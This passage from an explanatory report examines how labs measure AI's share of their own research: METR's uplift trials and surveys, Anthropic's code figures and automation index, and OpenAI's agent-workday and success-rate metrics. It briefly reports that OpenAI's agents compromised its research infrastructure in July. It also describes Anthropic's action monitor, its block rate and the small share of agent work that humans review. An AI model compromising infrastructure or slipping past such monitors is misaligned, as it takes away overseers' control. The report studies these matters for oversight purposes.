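| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

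Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too small. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

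Developers found it harder to say how long a task had taken when they used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some ran several at once. Some developers also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, in which case comparing times misses part of the effect.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that gain the most from AI are the first to drop out. METR has considered running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and assigning people instead of tasks to work without AI. Assigning people would stop developers from withholding tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect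 an effect. Neither trial covered research at a frontier lab, where staff have stronger models and depend on them more.

### Work that people do only because AI made it cheap

Some developers in the second trial told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit AI. The size of the uplift then depends on which list of tasks is used to measure it. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now makes eight a day instead of four, and still writes four documents.

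Suppose a worker splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes, and still does so after AI halves the time each code change takes. The work they used to do in a day would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%. Their new daily output would take 12 hours without AI, which is an uplift of 50%. The uplift in the value of the work lies between the two, and is 41% if value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. The gap between these measures widens as AI gets faster. If AI instead cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work.

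People who estimate how long their recent work would have taken without AI are measuring uplift on the new work, which is normally the highest of the three. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work on which this figure greatly exceeds the uplift in value. A related survey (METR, 2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the speedup for the whole week is 3.9-fold, even if the website adds almost nothing to the research.

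Kwa lists similar projects at METR, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Such work is worth at least the time it takes people with AI, or they would not choose to do it, but that time can be a small fraction of what the work would take by hand. Similarly, an Anthropic engineer valued 800 bug fixes at four years of human work, but that is a fair measure of their value only if Anthropic would otherwise have had someone spend four years on them.

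### What staff report

METR designed its survey to distinguish how much AI speeds up work from how much it increases the value of that work. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked them about value, for example how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the question.

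The figures for value are better defined, but they may still be too high. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew how far the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong views about AI.

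METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they already have to judge whether spending on AI tools pays off. It also warns that even an accurate figure for each person's gain would not show how much faster AI progress is going. People may get in one another's way, and some of the gain may come from agents working alone, which no individual would report.

Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of what agents did. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used January 2026 transcripts from seven of its technical staff working with the coding tool Claude Code. It estimated time savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold on that work. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on productivity uplift because they cover only work that people chose to give to AI.

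Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have risen far above the measured change in the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while its benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the 12-fold figure very little weight because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls.

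Greenblatt's formula gives a rough way to compare the two numbers. A true uplift of 12 would multiply the pace by about 3.9, above METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the whole acceleration. A pace multiplier of 1.7 would require an uplift of only about 2.6. Staff may be overstating their gains, extra labour may matter less than the formula assumes, or the newest gains may not yet have reached finished models, and the poll can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

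### Delegation, grading and shared ideas

As models improve, researchers give them harder work, which can hide progress. Suppose an agent completes nine out of ten easy tasks. Its successor completes all ten, so researchers add ten hard tasks, of which it completes five. The success rate has fallen from 90% to 75%, although the new agent is better. A lab can avoid this error by testing each model on the same set of tasks, but the set will gradually stop resembling the work its staff delegate.

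Toner and colleagues found that AI models also judge much of AI's work. A model may overlook the same mistakes as the model whose work it grades, particularly if the two had similar training. The lab would then count flawed work as progress, and more grading by the same model would not correct the error. People could estimate the size of the error by regrading a random sample without seeing the model's grades, but this would take some of the time that automated grading was meant to save.

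Estimates of uplift can also depend on AI judgement. In a 2025 study, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They had a language model read conversations and estimate how long each task would take with and without Claude. They then applied the average estimated saving, 80%, to the 11% of work for which people regularly use Claude. METR's main objection is that people bring Claude the parts of a job on which it helps most, a bias that would remain even if the time estimates were perfect. For example, translating one paragraph five times as fast does not make a translator's whole job five times as fast.

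Credit is hardest to divide when people and AI develop an idea together. Suppose a researcher asks a model for ten ways to stabilise a training run, picks one that the model ranked near the bottom, changes it, and has an agent test it. The lab needed both the model's list and the researcher's choice to find the method. Counting necessary contributions would therefore credit the model and the researcher each with the whole result, just as AI and compute each seemed to account for two thirds of the gain in pace.

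A clearer question is how much later the lab would have found the method without AI. If the researcher would have thought of it alone a week later, AI saved a week, however original its suggestion looked. If a competitor was about to publish the same method, AI may have saved even less. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so the answer is still a judgement.

For partly automated work, Toner and colleagues chose not to separate AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, because the contributions mix in complex ways. The data METR saw at Anthropic included the attribution of progress to specific staff, according to METR's list, which thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If such records credit researchers with their agents' contributions, they will understate AI's part.

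### Which of the four can a lab measure?

| Quantity | Best available method | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output | Automatic records of which code came from an agent | Precise for code, but with little connection to research value |
| Share of tasks led | Staff ratings of each task on a fixed list, with examples for each level | Useful for trends, but subjective and sensitive to how the lab weights the tasks |
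| Uplift | Randomised trials where people will still work without AI; otherwise surveys about value, checked against output and time records | Fairly good for short, defined tasks; only a rough range for a researcher's whole job |
| Counterfactual share | Measured change in pace, followed by a process of elimination and a model of how labour and compute combine | A wide range that depends on the chosen counterfactual |

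The two shares that a lab can count most easily are the least informative about whether AI is speeding up progress. They are still worth tracking, since a sudden rise in the share of tasks that AI leads would show that people were handing over more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. This works only if the metrics have different errors. Lines of code, time savings and staff surveys can all rise when people use AI for work of little value, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

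METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how well a lab can estimate the counterfactual share when it has unusually good data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's range covers only how much faster progress has become, so any estimate of AI's share must also include the uncertainty about causes.

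## What has Anthropic published, and how were its figures made?

Anthropic has released two main sets of figures on AI's part in its own research. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, collects internal data on code, staff opinion and tests of Claude. In September, Anthropic added an index of how much research work Claude leads, along with figures on its agents, monitoring and compute use. None of these figures measures the share of progress that would not have happened without AI, and what each implies about the pace of progress depends on how Anthropic produced it.

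### Code and staff estimates

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines of production code that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include code generated by other software. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure also covers scripts and experimental code.

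Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for people to copy, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The essay's detailed account uses 2024 as the baseline, but its opening gives 2021–2025, which would include a year when output was already rising.

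The two figures are consistent only if people type very little of the remaining code. If engineers wrote 20% of an eightfold output by hand, they would be typing 1.6 times as much code as before they had AI. But one employee told colleagues that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code. Either Claude's true share is well above 80%, or much of the rest is the automatically generated code that Anthropic mentions.

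Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that engineers would probably become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of very low-value code. The Decoder concluded in June that Anthropic's code output was rising rapidly but the real gain was unclear.

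For a more direct estimate, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude work people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and METR had found that developers can overestimate their gains.

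Anthropic has also estimated that this kind of uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger, about 40-fold, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood Research thinks that if uplift means each researcher works that much faster, a 40-fold gain would far more than double the pace, and it guesses that about fivefold would be enough to double it. The AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it, puts the figure at around eightfold.

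The disagreement comes down to how much labour matters in research. Suppose that compute stays fixed and the pace of progress is labour raised to some power. Each estimate then implies a different exponent, and a different effect for the fourfold uplift that staff reported:

| Source of the estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace | Implied exponent on labour | Pace multiplier at fourfold uplift |
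|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40-fold | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8-fold | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Redwood Research | About 5-fold | 0.43 | 1.8 |

METR's range for labour's weight in research, 0.12 to 0.35, includes 0.19 and 0.33 but not 0.43. Across these three values, a fourfold uplift could mean progress that is anywhere from 30% to 80% faster. Narrowing that range would take evidence on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, rather than a better survey.

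### Tests of Claude's research skills

Anthropic's essay also reports several tests of Claude, ranging from tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score to decisions about what to try next.

With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is sounder, because every model starts from the same code.

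For everyday coding, Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks staff gave them. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Staff may have given Claude harder tasks over that time, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. But a session can also look successful because neither the engineer nor the judge noticed a mistake.

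Code quality is harder to establish. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though opinions differed. Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer over old code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

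In the most ambitious test, an April project, agents proposed and ran their own experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, working for a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute.

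That is about ten times the hours two people work in a normal week, and each hour cost a little over $22. The comparison is strong evidence that cheap, persistent effort works when a computer can score each attempt, but weaker evidence that agents do better research per hour than people. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. If that happened often, agents would have to repeat much of their work in large experiments, where compute is scarce.

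To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. At each moment, the researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5 over the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

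Anthropic chose those moments because the person's decision left room for improvement, so the 64% success rate does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. At another 127 moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to leave room for improvement for Claude to beat them half the time.

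The 127 moments were a check on the judge. The low rate there suggests that the judge was not simply favouring answers from other Claude models, so the rise from 51% to 64% is useful evidence of improvement between models. However, with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

### How Anthropic built its automation index

The June figures covered code, opinions and selected tests, but not how much of the whole research process AI handles. Anthropic published a figure for that on 17 September, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the accompanying text, and outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measures at a workshop,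 according to Park's (2026) summary for Korean developers, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories.
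3. Claude researched how staff do these tasks and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model used this research to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

The index is about six times as detailed as Epoch AI's original list, with 378 categories compared with just over sixty tasks. Its categories come from records of what staff did, whereas Epoch AI drew up its list from published research and brainstorming.

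In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4). More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. None reached AL5, full autonomy.

Mint and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, both report that the 26% had been less than 1% in February, and attribute that figure to Anthropic. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, similarly describes it as effectively nothing at the start of the year. One weakness of the comparison is that the list of tasks comes from July. It would omit work that was common in February but had disappeared by July, and it may include tasks that hardly existed in February.

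A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a gradual change, even though it looks sudden. If a quarter of the work moved from AL3 to AL4 and nothing else changed, the average rating would rise by only a quarter of a level. Many tasks may have been just below the boundary in February, so a modest improvement in the models moved them over it together. The index could then rise more slowly if the remaining tasks are further from the boundary, even if models keep improving at the same rate.

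### What the 26% counts

The share of research work that Claude leads depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks, and IT之家's account of the method gives no weights. Suppose a lab has 100 categories of work, and AI leads 26 that together take up a tenth of the staff's time. AI then leads 26% of the work if every category counts equally, but 10% if the lab weights them by time. Weighting them by their importance to the next model might give a third figure, but there is no agreed way to measure importance.

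Even with ideal weights, 26% of the work would not be 26% of progress, because AI also speeds up tasks at AL3, which it does not lead. Suppose that the weights are the hours people used to spend on each task, that tasks at AL4 now take a tenth of those hours, and that tasks below AL3 take as long as before. If tasks at AL3 take half as long as before, the staff get through their work 2.2 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this makes progress 1.56 times as fast with fixed compute, and AI's counterfactual share is 36%. If tasks at AL3 instead take 90% as long as before, the counterfactual share is 18%, but the index would show 26% in both cases.

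A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected in a comment that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes the work a company takes on. This affects the index because Anthropic took its list of tasks from July 2026, when its staff already relied heavily on agents. The list may therefore include low-value work that staff took on only because it took little effort with AI.

The sources also affect which tasks the index can include. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug leaves a written record, but a researcher who spends a week considering which idea to pursue may leave very little. Anthropic says that choosing directions is the part of research where Claude is weakest. If Slack and documents capture less of this work than of other tasks, the index overstates how far automation has gone.

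Another weakness is that one Claude model gathers the evidence about Claude's contribution and a second, which may share the first's errors, rates that contribution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method for comparing labs. Park says outside verification of the index would require a shared method and a check of the rating model by a third party or by another company's model.

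Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and promises to keep publishing the measurements. ANI's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'* reports that the company's aim is to minimise the gap between what the labs know and what the public knows. Repeated measurements with the same method would be useful even if the 26% figure is wrong, because a constant bias would still leave the trend visible. They would be less useful if Anthropic replaced the rating model with a newer Claude each time, because a change in the rater could look like a change in the work.

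### Agents, monitoring and compute for safety

Alongside the index, Anthropic reported that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform alone. A monitor checks all of these agents' actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions.

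A second system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week, of which people review about one in every one to two million.

A block rate of 0.002% could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor misses much of what they attempt. Full coverage doesn't show which is true. According to Park, it would help to know how often the monitor catches known examples of bad behaviour, and to have independent testers try to get past it. The figures do show that people see almost none of the agents' work themselves. If AI leads a growing share of research, Anthropic will depend mostly on other AI systems to notice when that research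 goes wrong.

Anthropic also examined how it divided its compute during the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development. Both figures exclude compute used for other purposes, such as serving customers.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers these shares conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute used for safety classifiers, which are models that detect harmful use. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share of compute does not necessarily mean a low share of staff or attention. The figures cover only one week, which is a short sample, and the share would fall in any week when the company started a large training run, even if its safety research continued unchanged.

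Anthropic has a practical reason to report compute despite these problems. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could help to enforce an agreed slowdown. Outsiders could check how Anthropic divides its compute among categories by rerunning its classifier on a random sample of jobs, if the company also published its category definitions.

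### Updates since September

On 16 October Anthropic released *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own workforce. By August, agents in interactive sessions, where they work with a person, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Inc. Russia reports that agents' hours first overtook people's in March, and that the number of code changes engineers submitted rose fivefold in six months.

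The 30,000 agents suggest a much higher total. If that many ran around the clock and Anthropic's staff of about 3,500 worked 40 hours a week, agents would work about 36 hours for every hour staff worked. The staff figure dates from October, and the two counts may define an agent's hours differently. Still, the gap suggests most agents were running without anyone in the session.

Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't explain the increase. The tools may not account for all of it, though, because employees may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it.

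The study identifies human attention as the new bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Inc. Russia reports that managing agents now takes up 22% of interactive sessions, up from 10%, and that the average employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Company growth explains part of the increase in meetings, but the increase was 16% even among technical staff who do not manage others. These findings fit the "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues described.

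Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, agrees that people are the bottleneck but points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent may wait overnight for an answer without delaying anything important. To connect the waiting time to the pace of research, Anthropic would have to show that its models would be ready sooner if people responded faster.

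Some employees told the researchers that strategy, which used to take a fifth of their time, was becoming 90% of the job. If strategic work still takes as long, a job that once took 100 hours, 20 of them on strategy, would now take about 22 hours, a speedup of 4.5 times. This is close to the fourfold estimate from the March poll, but the two are not independent evidence because both rely on how Anthropic's staff see their own work.

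METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data than any of these publications, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stands against the thresholds in its safety policy. That analysis would address how fast the work moves, whereas the September index measures only who does it.

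*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released on 4 December, gives one measure of Anthropic's research results. It shows the trend in the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's publication of the same measure for its own models. He finds loss useful for research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. Loss does not reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning, and it can fall because of more compute, better ideas from people or better ideas from AI.

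## What have OpenAI and the other labs published?

OpenAI reports many separate indicators of AI's part in its research but does not combine them into a single figure for AI's share. It published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026, followed by *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with more kinds of evidence, on 18 November. Google DeepMind has released a smaller set of figures in a safety report.

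### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and in its first report it announced that it had met this goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision on deep learning (the technique behind today's models) and alignment.

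Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Fortune (2026) also noted that the company had met the goal by its own metrics.

The definition allows a lot of human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. The longest tasks in OpenAI's main results from November also take four to eight hours, and agents finished only 35% of those without human help. There is therefore less public evidence for the claim about tasks lasting a few days than for the rest of the definition.

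### How much the agents work

OpenAI's November report separates the inputs to research, the process that turns them into model capabilities, and the outputs. The inputs include data, human labour and compute, but OpenAI focuses on coding agents.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than people's. An agent-workday measures running time, whatever the agent achieves, so the ratio does not show that each person gained the equivalent of three additional researchers, though Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails adds a full workday, four times as much as one that takes two hours to fix a fault that would occupy an engineer for two days.

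Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Calendar days include weekends, so if people work five days a week, this is about 8 agent-workdays per human workday. That is more than two and a half times the August figure, if both cover the same staff. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

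Another measure is what each researcher's daily use of agents would cost at OpenAI's list prices. Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* gives the median for July, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* gives the September figures.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
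|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median rose about 15-fold in three months. These amounts are not what OpenAI pays to run the agents, and they also rise when staff switch to a more expensive model, even if they do no more with it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, $2,400 a day would buy up to 48 million tokens, far more than one person could read in a day.

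According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours*, agent output for the typical research employee grew 124-fold between December and the September report. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and because experiments need compute.

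OpenAI also gives some data on the other inputs. Documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came partly from new staff and partly from researchers who moved into the area. It sped up after OpenAI's response to a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI's data on compute suggest that a lab can restrict its strongest model and still use nearly all of its chips. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted Astra further because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the compute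 used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of that decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

### What the agents can finish alone

Several of OpenAI's indicators measure the research process. Code per active contributor is several times higher than it was before 2025. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This number rose as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, became more widely used, but OpenAI also had much more compute for experiments.

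A drop in requests for help at OpenAI is also evidence that AI is assisting its researchers. Finance.ua reports that daily requests to an internal technical support service more than halved between January and August. Attendance also fell at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is stronger evidence than a rise in lines of code, because people with a broken experiment would probably keep asking colleagues unless they were getting answers elsewhere. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. However, troubleshooting is only one part of research.

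OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to categorize the text its agents produced. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure already dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision that commits a month of compute may take only one sentence to write.

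The most informative figures are AI agents' success rates on tasks that researchers gave them. In its September report, OpenAI described using another AI agent to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. In the November report, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

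Success varies greatly with the kind of work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of the figures in this table.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
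| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

For broader categories of work, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. By Amdahl's law, this unevenness limits the overall gain. Agents can also be useful before they are reliable. The figure for training environments is low, but the lab employee at the Georgetown workshop was already using AI to generate them in bulk in 2025.

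How much time an agent with a 46% success rate saves depends on how long people take to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task whenever the agent fails. Trying the agent first reduces the average time to 2.8 hours at March's 23% success rate and to 2.1 hours at October's 46%. If checking takes a full hour, the averages are 3.3 and 2.6 hours, so using the agent would have wasted time in March and saved some in October. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

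OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Staff who learn which tasks suit an agent will raise its success rate even if the model stays the same. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably biases the figures towards work that is easy to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same data to argue that popular forecasts exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after adjusting that figure upwards for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Time-horizon estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long. He finds that the gap grew between June and October.

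Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% can describe the same agents. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the time horizon at 80% success is much shorter than at about 50%. Part of the gap with the benchmarks arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times as fast. Researchers can also give an agent a rough request and correct it after seeing the first attempt, which is often sensible but does not count as success without help. Naam's evidence is strong that benchmark horizons don't describe daily research well, but weaker on how much agents speed that research up.

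### What staff would give up to keep them

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate question about their team's compute, the median answer was 30%.

These answers give a rough estimate of uplift. If a team would do as well with agents and 60% of its people as with all of its people and no agents, the agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.67. This is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR found when it asked people about the value of their work. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplier would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute implies progress about 1.2 times as fast. Both estimates are well below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic.

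The comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical. Some staff may also have imagined going back to older agents, so their answers would leave out part of what AI contributes. Others may have been reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons mostly unrelated to output. Still, asking people what they would give up makes them weigh agents against something whose value they know, unlike asking how much faster they work.

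A smaller poll used a question close to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than have the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The sample is small, but the result is too one-sided to be chance, and it supports OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not show that the model is the better engineer, because a researcher might prefer a model that answers immediately and can run in many copies even if a person would do each task better.

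### Where the key ideas came from

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where the main ideas behind its two latest flagship models came from. Of all the evidence the labs have published, these interviews come closest to attributing progress, because OpenAI started from improvements that ended up in a model and asked who thought of them. Low-value side projects cannot inflate the result, as they can with measures based on code or time savings.

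InfoCity reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the company described it as the first model that earlier models had played a substantial role in training. In the interviews, researchers who worked on its pretraining credited people with every idea they considered central, and said models had helped implement those ideas.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eleven weeks later, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training (the work that follows pretraining) and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

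The researcher and Codex share credit for the idea that needed Codex's change. AI's counterfactual share depends on how soon someone at OpenAI would have thought of the same change without AI.

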